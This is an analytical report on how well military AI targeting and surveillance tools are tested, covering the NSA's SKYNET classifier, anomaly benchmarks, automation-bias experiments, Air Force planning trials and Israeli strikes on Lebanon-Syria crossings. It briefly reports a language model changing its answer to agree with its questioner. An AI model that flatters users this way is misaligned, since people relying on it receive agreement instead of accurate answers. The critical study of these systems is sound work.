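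None of these checks can detect a change that nobody has recorded. If a clinic moves into an empty barracks without altering the building, old notes and maps will still label it a barracks, and it may still look like one in a recent image. Discovering the clinic would require watching the people going in and out, or having a source who lives nearby.

Checking the warnings will also take time. If a list of 1,000 targets had 10 wrong ones, a program that flagged 8 of those and 15 percent of the correct targets would give staff about 157 warnings, of which only about one in twenty would be genuine. At half an hour each, checking them would take nearly 80 hours, and a civilian-harm team of one could not finish in three days. The two wrong targets that the program missed would carry no warning, and staff would now have a better reason to assume that somebody had checked them.

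## Tests of software that looks for suspicious movement

Some programs follow phones, vehicles or ships, join the sightings into journeys, and pick out the journeys that look suspicious. They therefore do at least part of the interpreting, the step at which the analysts in Kabul went wrong. Few public tests measure how well these programs work. The most detailed figures come from slides that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

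### How a model scores a journey

The simplest model starts from a table of counts like the one for the fishing vessel in the first section. Of the vessel's 32 moves from location 1, 9 ended at location 2. Suppose that only one ended at location 3. The model scores each move by its rarity, usually as the negative logarithm of its probability, so that the scores of successive moves can be added. In base 2, the move to location 2 has a probability of 9/32 and scores about 1.8, while the move to location 3 has a probability of 1/32 and scores 5. A move that the vessel had never made would have an infinite score, so modellers usually add one to the count of every possible move.

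A journey of nine ordinary moves and one rare one then scores about 21.5. But a journey of twelve ordinary moves scores about 22, so it ranks as more suspicious than the shorter journey with a rare move. Dividing the score by the number of moves corrects this, but then a single rare move in a very long journey barely affects the result. Somebody has to choose between the two methods, and the choice affects which journeys analysts look at. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* argues more generally that the parameters designers set in military AI determine what counts as abnormal.

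More elaborate models also consider the time of day, the length of each stop and who else made the trip. They can detect subtler departures from routine, but they still score a journey by how rare it is. If each of a million phone users in a city makes one very unusual journey a year, about 2,700 of them do so on an average day. Most of these people are going to funerals, hospitals or job interviews. Ten smugglers driving to an unfamiliar meeting point would be on the same list, with similar scores.

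The alternative is to give the software examples of the people it should find and have it look for others who behave like them. The NSA tried this in Pakistan.

### SKYNET's seven couriers

SKYNET was an experiment in finding al-Qaeda's couriers from the way they used their phones. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces an internal NSA presentation about it, dated 5 June 2012. The NSA had records of about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person may have several selectors. The records were metadata, such as when a phone made a call and which mast it connected to, and did not include what people said.

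In this experiment, the NSA deliberately ignored chains of contacts, unlike the officials who spoke of boats "three hops away" from a gang. It wanted to find strangers who behaved alike, including couriers who had never called a known member of al-Qaeda. A person could therefore get a high score without having contacted anyone suspicious.

The analysts described each phone by 80 features. *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska, 2025) lists some of them from the leaked material, including low use, frequent switching off, travelling companions, visits to airports and permanent moves. The known couriers had connected to more masts than typical users, a sign that they travelled more.

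The NSA knew of only seven couriers, or strictly speaking seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card. For each of the seven in turn, it trained the software on the other six and a random sample of phones, then checked whether the software could find the one left out. It used 100,000 random phones and assumed that they all belonged to innocent people, which was probably very nearly true.

The table shows the results. The false alarm rates apply when the software is set so that it misses half of the couriers.

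| Method | Examples of couriers | False alarm rate | Phones among the 500 highest scores that the NSA was already monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Similarity to the average courier | The seven | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest | The seven | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest | The seven, plus numbers from NSA reports | 0.008% | 21 |

A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to a phone, such as how many masts it has used, and classifies it as a courier's or not. The forest worked far better than averaging the couriers' features and looking for phones close to the average. In early experiments the averaging method had an error rate of 10 to 20 percent, but it did "much worse" when the NSA compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The earlier comparison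 had presumably included phones that were easier to distinguish from couriers' phones.

The false alarm rate of 0.18 percent is imprecise because it depends on where the software ranked the middle one of seven couriers, and one more courier could have changed it a lot. Finding three or four of the seven is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent.

The NSA also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each courier's place in the ranking. The random forest scored about 1/10, which it could have got by ranking one courier second, another fifth, and the other five far down the list. Adding the numbers from the reports reduced the false alarm rate but lowered this score to 1/14.

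Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the project "bad science". He said the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the software on the records it used for training. His objection does not apply to the couriers, because the NSA held each of them back from training in turn. It may apply to the random phones, because the slides do not make clear whether the same 100,000 were used for both training and testing. If they were, the reported false alarm rate is too low, because a random forest can partly memorise the cases it has seen.

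Even a test on properly separated data would have had too few examples. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) explains that the more features a model uses, the more meaningless correlations it will find. Suppose each of the 80 features were a yes-or-no question to which half of all phone users would answer yes. The chance that seven unconnected people all give the same answer to one question is 1 in 64. With 80 questions, they will probably all agree on about one by chance, and the software may treat that answer as a sign that someone is a courier.

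The seven couriers may also have been connected. If they worked for the same network and drove the same roads, finding the seventh from the other six would be fairly easy, and the test would provide little evidence of how well the software could find couriers elsewhere.

To get more examples, the NSA searched its intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. It therefore chose the new examples partly for the behaviour that the software was supposed to discover. If some of these people were in the reports only because an analyst had found their journeys suspicious, the software was learning to reproduce the analyst's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

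The 21 monitored phones among the 500 highest scores are weak evidence for the same reason, though the NSA took them as a sign that it was "on the right track". They show that the software agreed with the NSA's analysts far more often than chance would predict. But the NSA could have been monitoring those phones for other reasons, and if any were among the added examples, the software was only finding phones it had already been given.

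### Ahmad Zaidan and the 99,000 phones

The NSA then ran the software on all 55 million phones. Among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the phone with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden before the attacks of September 2001, and later interviewed other militant leaders. A reporter who visits such people in remote places travels much as their couriers do. The software may have measured his behaviour correctly, but his phone records could not show why he travelled.

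The slide also gives Zaidan's number in TIDE, the US government's central database of known and suspected terrorists, so somebody had suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. Zaidan's reporting trips could easily have caused both the entry and the score, but an analyst who saw both might have thought they confirmed each other.

Popular Science and Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) both calculated how many other innocent people the software might flag. Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent would produce 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 percent would still produce 4,400.

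The chance that a flagged phone belongs to a courier also depends on how many couriers there are. Nobody outside al-Qaeda knew the number, so the table is based on two invented numbers and the assumption that the software finds half of the couriers.

| Couriers' phones among the 55 million | False alarm rate | Couriers' phones flagged | Innocent phones flagged | Chance that a flagged phone is a courier's |
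|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | About 1 in 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | About 1 in 10 |

A single accuracy figure is misleading. If 100 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers, a program that never flags anyone is right about 99.9998 percent of the phones. Verhelst and colleagues similarly warn that a 99.9 percent accurate program will still misjudge 10,000 people in a population of 10 million.

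The 99,000 figure is based on the assumption that the NSA would act on every phone above a fixed score, but the slides show analysts looking at only the top 500, or one phone in 110,000, which they could examine one by one. The slides do not show how many of the 479 phones that the NSA was not already monitoring belonged to couriers, so the error rate at the top of the list is unknown.

The list may also have served only to guide further investigation. Nextgov notes that SKYNET could have been part of ordinary surveillance, such as tracking suspects' travel. A 1 in 90 chance that a phone belongs to a courier could not justify a missile strike, but it might be a reason to look at the phone's records more closely, even though an innocent owner would lose some privacy.

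Anwar and Klonowska call SKYNET's output a kill list and say that some of the people on it were targets of drone attacks. They relied mostly on the leaked slides and on a lawsuit that Zaidan brought, and neither source identifies a listed person whom the United States attacked. In 2018 an American judge dismissed Zaidan's part of the lawsuit because Zaidan had shown no link between SKYNET and any list of people to kill. The government did not have to reveal how it used the scores, so the ruling does not prove that there was no link.

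No public evidence shows that SKYNET selected anyone for a strike. The suspicion that it did is understandable, because the CIA had been carrying out signature strikes in the same country. A high score could have gone into someone's file as one more reason to suspect him. Popular Science says the NSA may have improved the method or abandoned it after 2012. According to Anwar and Klonowska, little information has emerged since 2016.

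### Planted anomalies and ship tracks

In 2023 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme called HAYSTAC. It aims to model normal human movement and work out what makes an activity stand out from it. Researchers in this field struggle to find data, because real phone records rarely come with a reliable account of who was doing something wrong, and publishing them would expose everyone in them.

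NUMOSIM, a public benchmark released in 2024, contains the movements of simulated people, with abnormal behaviour added to some of them. The locations of these anomalies are known, so anyone can count how many a program finds and how many false alarms it raises.

Even a perfect result would show only that the program can find the kinds of unusual movement the researchers thought to plant. It might detect that a man has started driving to another town at night, but the benchmark cannot test whether it can distinguish smuggling from visits to a sick mother.

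Places may be easier to judge than people. Verhelst and colleagues think software is better at predicting where and when crimes will happen than who will commit them, and they cite a study that predicted car thefts in New York very accurately. The police have thousands of car thefts to learn from because owners report them, but nobody reports an arms delivery. A program looking for smuggling routes would learn mostly from places that somebody had already searched, and might keep sending analysts back to them.

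Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through a system called AIS. *Pattern of life analysis for diverse data types* (Spence, Southall and colleagues, 2016) describes software from the research institute SRI that uses these broadcasts to work out the routines of ports, routes and vessels. Users can add aerial surveillance or a database of news events, ask questions about the results, and test what-if scenarios. The software is closer to intelligence fusion than SKYNET was, and it leaves more of the interpretation to people.

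Such a system depends on ships broadcasting their positions honestly. A crew can switch off the transmitter or send a false position, and many small boats, like those in the drug-route strikes, do not carry a transmitter. A gap in a ship's track may mean that the crew is hiding something, that equipment broke, or that the signal was lost. An analyst usually cannot tell which from the track alone, so a researcher who labels every gap as suspicious is assuming what the test was meant to find out.

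### When conditions change

A program can do well in a test and then fail on data that differs from its training data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported one such failure in December 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, said an experimental program for recognising targets performed well at first, with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time.

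The program reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data. Suppose a unit requires analysts to check only labels with a confidence score below 80 percent. If every label scored 90 percent, none would be checked, although three in four were wrong. Using the scores would make things worse here, because analysts would pay less attention to a wrong label if its score was high.

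Simpson gave these figures in a talk and did not say how many images were used or define "accurate". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the trial cannot show which of them caused the failure. But the basic result is believable, since Maven's models also performed worse when they were first used on snowy scenes in Ukraine.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, blames such failures on training data that mostly show things from one viewpoint. Developers would normally collect more varied examples, but Defense One notes that armed forces may have plenty of one type of image and very few of any other. Pictures of enemy missiles from every angle are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Many developers therefore generate artificial images from real ones, but these help only as far as they resemble what the sensor will record. Simpson did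 not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

Patterns of movement can change even faster than the appearance of a missile. When fighting between the Pakistani army and the Taliban drove families out of the tribal areas, their phones would have connected to new masts, travelled in groups and settled in a new place. SKYNET's features included both permanent moves and travelling companions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 percent of the 55 million phones belonged to displaced people and that the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of those. That would add 27,500 false alarms. Nobody could have predicted this from the false-alarm rate that the NSA measured in quieter times.

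The software also has to work against people who change their behavior to avoid detection. If couriers learn that switching a phone off looks suspicious, they can leave their phones on at home, and their location records will look like those of people who never travel.

### Language models

A language model could help with a different part of the work by reading reports and suggesting what a journey means. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, what such models could do for armed forces. Copilot's suggestions for intelligence analysis were finding patterns in large amounts of data, predicting threats and writing reports. They also had it summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report, and thought it did this well.

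A model's description of its own abilities is poor evidence of what it can do. Copilot's suggestions changed when Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation on another day. It first offered to process information about fast-moving situations in real time, then agreed under further questioning that it was better suited to long-term analysis. The second answer may well be right, but a model that tends to agree with its user would have given it even if it were wrong.

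Much stronger models have appeared since, and they probably write better summaries. An officer can check a summary against the original document, but he cannot check a model's explanation of the traffic at a river crossing against the reports, because they may not contain the true explanation. Measuring how often models explain such traffic correctly requires cases in which somebody later found out who was using the crossing and why.

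None of these tests starts with raw reports, ends with a judgement about what is happening at a place, and compares that judgement with both the real answer and the conclusions of a team of human analysts given the same material. The NSA used real phone records and had seven known couriers, but it measured only how well the software ranked phones. In the Air Force trial, the program only had to recognise missiles. An intelligence agency may have run a fuller test in secret.

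Software can be tested against analysts because people sometimes search what analysts suspect. The Coast Guard stopped 212 suspected drug boats and recorded what was on board. Researchers could give a program and a team of analysts equal time and the intelligence available before each search, then ask both which boats were carrying contraband. A program that always answered "yes" would be right about 171 of the 212 boats, or 81 percent, so the test would have to score how well each side recognised the 41 boats without contraband. It would also need some searches of boats that nobody suspected, to measure each side's false alarm rate.

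## Experiments on people who check a machine's recommendation

Armed forces usually answer doubts about targeting software by pointing out that a person approves every strike, which only helps if that person can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to reject it. Researchers have tested this with simulated drone missions and pictures of aircraft, and the US Air Force has compared planning software with its own staff. Few of the participants had ever chosen a target, so applying the results to people who do requires some care.

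### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a simulated drone mission around a memory test. Each participant saw eight images in about five seconds, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

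The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and left the final decision to them. They did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
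| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

An accuracy of 41 percent is worse than chance. Accuracy fell that low because most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed, so across all trials its advice lowered accuracy by roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

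The participants had some reason to defer, though. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them afterwards whether they or the robot had been right. It makes sense to defer if you are unsure and think your partner is competent. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident initially than those who kept them.

People do better when they can see a machine's record. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports experiments in which participants learned the true answer after each decision and trusted accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Targeting staff may be closer to Holbrook's participants in this respect, because after bombing a building they may never find out who was using it.

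Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". A trained analyst can replay the video or ask a colleague, and no army would knowingly buy software that gives random answers. The percentages therefore do not apply to military targeting. The tendency to defer to the machine more plausibly does, at least for an officer who is unsure and cannot look up the answer.

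### Aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

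Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice would have matched their initial answers about half the time, so they may have changed their answers in nearly half of the rounds where it differed.

Willingness to follow the algorithm depended on how much people knew about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects the overconfidence. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

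It is also hard to know how much harm the switching did. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. An experienced imagery analyst would have more accuracy to lose, but would probably also be more confident and so might switch less often, as participants who did better in practice did.

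### Military cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft task with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, the participants closest to serving personnel in any of these studies. It compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. When the algorithm was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

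The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' behaviour is desirable in a targeting officer, provided that the testing was real. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research showing that, apart from those based on physics, few military models of tactics or operations have been adequately validated.

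Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI probably helped its cadets, but nobody was randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public, and five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill to adjust for. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when many more people had used AI.

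Kahn and colleagues also report evidence of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They classed 44 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45 percent of the public's as rejections of correct advice. These figures are probably far too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and had an algorithm as adviser in 44 percent of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis includes 516 rounds, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change anything.

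In war, trained crews have both rejected a machine's correct identification and gone along with a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn write that in 2003 errors in the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and that the crews' established practice had been to go along with the automated settings.

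People still seem to be swayed by a machine's advice after working with it for months. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. Each cadet then faced an invented war dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After recording a first choice, the cadet heard the adviser recommend minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 moved towards that option, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 changed their choice again.

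The dilemma had no correct answer, so this was not a test of automation bias. Some cadets might also have changed their minds simply because they were asked again, and the experiment had no group without an adviser to measure how many did. But the result matters for weighing civilian harm, where an officer must also decide something he cannot look up. If he would accept either of two opposite recommendations, his approval adds little to whichever one the software makes.

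### When the software plans better

The Air Force's DASH trials are the best evidence here that software can improve military decisions. In these three short trials, held in 2025, software developers worked alongside the staff who direct air operations. The task in the second trial, held in July and August, was to choose the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software took under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were.

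Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was less positive about the quality of the plans. The software produced ten in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, so a reviewer would need more expertise to catch them.

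The number of options also creates work for the reviewer. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a proposed correction. At that rate, 300 options would include 90 invalid ones.

According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people in the third trial, in September, took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were workable. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were workable.

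Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and some of them were fairly junior. The developer of the winning software had reformatted all the briefing material so the program could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations.

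The 48 and 97 percent figures also compare people against software, so they do not measure how well a person would check the software's plans. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, and one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said the output gave her team "a solid starting point". But a reviewer whose own plans fail half the time might also reject good ones. To show that people and software together do better than either alone, the Air Force would need to publish results for all three.

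For targeting staff, the trials are fairly realistic for the later stages of planning a strike, since military personnel took part. They are much less informative about choosing targets, because a plan to hit a building can be workable even if the building is a school.

Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported in September that the latest of these Air Force trials had tested how the Air Force and Space Force manage a battle together.

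### Twelve minutes each

Maven can reportedly process 5,000 proposed targets a day. If 100 reviewers each worked ten hours a day, they would have 60,000 minutes in total, or 12 minutes per target. If two people had to check each target separately, each would have six minutes. These staffing figures are hypothetical, and breaks, briefings and shift changes would reduce the time further.

Reviewers can spend more time on some proposals than on others. If 4,000 of the proposals are simple enough to check in three minutes each, reviewers can spend 48 minutes on each of the other 1,000. But somebody must first decide which are simple, and the Air Force's missile-recognition program showed that software's own confidence can be a poor guide.

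In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With four stages, the same 100 people would have three minutes per review, so the proposal requires far more reviewers or far fewer targets.

The army targeter's account of clicking "accept, accept, accept" shows what a fast review can look like, but one man's recollection cannot establish how common such reviews are. Katrina Manson, who reported his account, thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding as the work speeds up, according to GZERO Media.

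Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

More time helps a reviewer only if they have something to check the proposal against. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 proposals are wrong. In 50, the software has misread a good picture, for example by labelling a bus as a missile launcher. In the other 200, it has worked correctly from bad information, such as an old database entry or a tip about a different house. A reviewer who sees only the picture, the entry and the tip can find the 50, but could not find the 200 even with 12 hours instead of 12 minutes, because nothing they see contradicts the bad information.

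To find those, the reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use, such as a new satellite image, a list of schools or a call to someone who knows the town. Israeli analysts have to examine the sources behind the Gospel's suggestions, but if those are the same sources the program used, the analysts can mostly check only its reasoning. Confirmation bias can still distort how people read new evidence, as it did in Kabul.

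Once the symbol had gone, Holbrook's participants had only their memory to check the advice against. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they followed bad advice far less often. The two groups differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

None of these experiments tested what happens when a machine fails to give a warning. The aircraft task could not test this, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. The experiments therefore don't cover the mistake at Minab, where some staff reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance.

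### Remedies with some evidence behind them

People often suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in all four experiments on advice did this, but most of Holbrook's participants still deferred to a robot that was guessing, and about half of Tossell's cadets still moved towards their adviser's recommendation. Recording a judgement first may still help, but measuring its effect would require a comparison group that saw the advice straight away. The practice at least shows how often people change their minds, and in which direction.

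The most encouraging figures are for training. West Point cadets followed 8 percent of the wrong advice they received, while members of the public followed 18 percent. If training caused the whole difference, it more than halved the errors, but some of the gap probably comes from who attends West Point and how well they recognise aircraft. A fair test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of targeting staff, then give the whole group the same mixture of good and bad recommendations.

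Making the machine less humanlike had only a small effect. In the online drone experiment, Holbrook and colleagues replaced the talking humanoid robot with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, which is what military software mostly looks like. The share of participants who deferred to the machine when it disagreed with them fell from 68 to 65 percent.

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research suggests that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently.

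Holbrook and colleagues also point to "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they can rely on the machine. The software might require a period of deliberation before showing its recommendation, or show it only on request. An earlier experiment found that such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, and most people already know something about food. An officer will not learn who lives in the building by waiting for a recommendation.

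## Border crossings between Syria and Lebanon, and what the law asks a person to judge

On 4 October 2024 Israeli aircraft cratered the highway from Beirut to Damascus near Masnaa, the main border crossing between Lebanon and Syria. The Israeli army said that Hezbollah, an Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, was bringing weapons in through the crossing. Hundreds of thousands of people were leaving Lebanon at the time to escape Israeli bombing, many of them by the same road.

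### Roads that smugglers and refugees shared

Human Rights Watch (2024) used photographs and videos to locate three craters across all three lanes of the highway, about 500 metres from the crossing point and five kilometres from the Syrian border. The day before the strike, the Israeli army's spokesman, Avichay Adraee, said Lebanon should inspect incoming trucks and turn back any carrying weapons. He wrote that the army would "not hesitate to act" if forced to, according to TRT World's *Israeli strike cuts off key road used by thousands to flee Lebanon*. Lebanon's transport minister, Ali Hamieh, said the same day that the crossing was under the state's authority.

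The army also said it had bombed a Hezbollah tunnel under the border on 3 October. L'Orient Today's *Israel claims to have struck 'Hezbollah tunnel' between Lebanon and Syria* (2024) gives its length as about 3.5 kilometres. A tunnel that short could not both cross the border and reach craters five kilometres away. The army also struck the road a day after the tunnel. The tunnel was therefore probably a separate target, and the claim, even if true, does not explain why the army cut the highway.

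Two days before the strike, the UN's humanitarian office reported that about 177,000 Syrians and 63,000 Lebanese had fled into Syria by land. The Lebanese government put the number at more than 300,000 in ten days. After the strike, vehicles could no longer pass, and families carried small children and luggage around the craters. Al Mounes (2024) reported that two weeks later people were still climbing through a hole 10 metres deep and 30 metres wide.

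By about 25 October the UN refugee agency's count had reached nearly 430,000, according to L'Orient Today. Comparing that with the Lebanese figure gives about 6,000 people a day in the three weeks after the strike, down from 30,000 a day before it. The strike very probably explains some of the fall, but it cannot explain all of it, because the two counts come from different bodies and many of the people who wanted to leave had already gone.

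The border has six official crossings and many unofficial routes. Israel attacked several crossings that autumn, including Masnaa. In late September it bombed a bridge at the Matraba crossing, injuring eight border staff, according to the crossing's director. On 25 October it hit Jousieh, which left three crossings working, according to *Destruction of Lebanon-Syria border crossings in Israeli airstrikes creates difficulties* (Aji, 2024). The refugee agency's spokeswoman knew of no evacuation order before that strike. Two more strikes hit Jousieh in November, and Al-Monitor (2024) quotes a UN official saying that attacks had also struck "humanitarian structures".

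Israeli strikes continued after the ceasefire of November 2024. On 21 January 2026 the Israeli army bombed four crossings in the Hermel area that it said Hezbollah used to smuggle weapons, according to Kurdistan24's *Israel Strikes Four Border Crossings Between Syria and Lebanon*. Shafaq News' *Israeli strikes hit eastern Lebanon* (2026) dates the attack to 23 January and reports that one strike hit an agricultural site 150 metres from the border. Both descriptions may be right, because a farm track can serve as an unofficial crossing.

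On the same day as the Hermel strikes, the army killed Muhammad Awasha near Sidon. It called him a senior arms smuggler and said he had ordered goods through a shell company, according to JNS's *IDF hits Hezbollah arms routes, top smuggler* (2026). Others could in principle check that account, because it concerns a named man and his business. The army published little about the four crossings beyond saying that Hezbollah used them.

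In April 2026, during a new war, the Israeli army told people to leave the Masnaa crossing and said it would attack it. Lebanese officials moved about 200 trucks into customs yards, while Syria suspended traffic and said the crossing served only civilians, according to LaPresse's *Libano, operazioni al confine con la Siria dopo l'avviso di Israele* (2026). On 16 November the air force bombed what the army called a weapons shipment at Janta, just after it had entered Lebanon. The army said Hezbollah had moved "numerous weapons shipments" through the area before, as The Times of Israel's *Israel targets arms shipment in rare strike in Lebanon's eastern Beqaa Valley* (2026) reports. Lebanon's state news agency reported no casualties or damage, according to Arab News' *Israel strikes eastern Lebanon near Syrian border*.

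The army has not explained how it selected any of these places. None of these accounts mentions the Gospel or any other program, so people may have done all the selection, or software may have done much of it. Human Rights Watch had not verified whether, or how much, Hezbollah used the crossings. The general claim is believable, because Iran had long supplied Hezbollah through Syria while Bashar al-Assad ruled there. But his government fell in December 2024, so past smuggling under his protection is weaker evidence of what crosses the border now.

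### When a road becomes a military objective

The main treaty on choosing targets is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Lebanon and Syria are parties to it. The treaty does not bind Israel, which never signed it, or the United States and Iran, which signed but did not ratify it. Most of its rules on targets still bind these three states as customary law, though they dispute some details. Customary law arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory.

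Under Article 52, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. An object can make that contribution through its nature, location, purpose or use. An area of land can also qualify, as Britain and several other states declared when they joined the Protocol. The usual example is a mountain pass that an enemy needs. A whole border district does not qualify just because smugglers cross it somewhere, and Article 51 forbids bombarding separate targets in a populated area as if they were one.

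If Hezbollah's lorries were using the highway, it counted as a military objective, even with thousands of refugees on it. Article 52 does not exempt an object because civilians also use it. Planners take the civilians into account later, when they weigh the harm an attack would do.

The second test, whether the strike gave a definite advantage, is harder. A crater stops lorries, but smugglers had other routes, and people could still carry lighter loads across on foot. The advantage was slight if the strike delayed a few crates of rifles by two days, but considerable if Hezbollah was waiting for missiles too heavy for any other road. Software could count lorries, map the alternative roads and estimate the delay, but somebody judging the advantage would also have to know what the weapons were for and what the army planned to do in the meantime.

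### Doubt and verification

Under Article 52, an attacker must also presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The article's examples are places of worship, homes and schools. A customs shed or a farm also fits this description well, but a highway fits it less well because armies have always used highways. Article 50 has a similar rule for people, which covers a lorry driver. The United States long denied that the presumption was customary law, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

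The Protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage. Suppose a program gives a 70 percent chance that a lorry is carrying arms. That number is useful only if somebody has searched enough lorries with that score to know that about seven in ten carry arms. Even then, a commander must decide whether a 30 percent chance that the lorry has no arms is the kind of doubt that should stop him. A program that raises a crossing's score because smugglers used it two years ago may in effect reverse the presumption of civilian use, since the crossing is treated as suspicious until new evidence clears it.

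Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A physical search is the best way to find out what a lorry is carrying, and Adraee himself had proposed one. Israel had reason to distrust a Lebanese search, given Hezbollah's power in the country, and could hardly send its own inspectors, so it had to rely on cameras, intercepts and informants.

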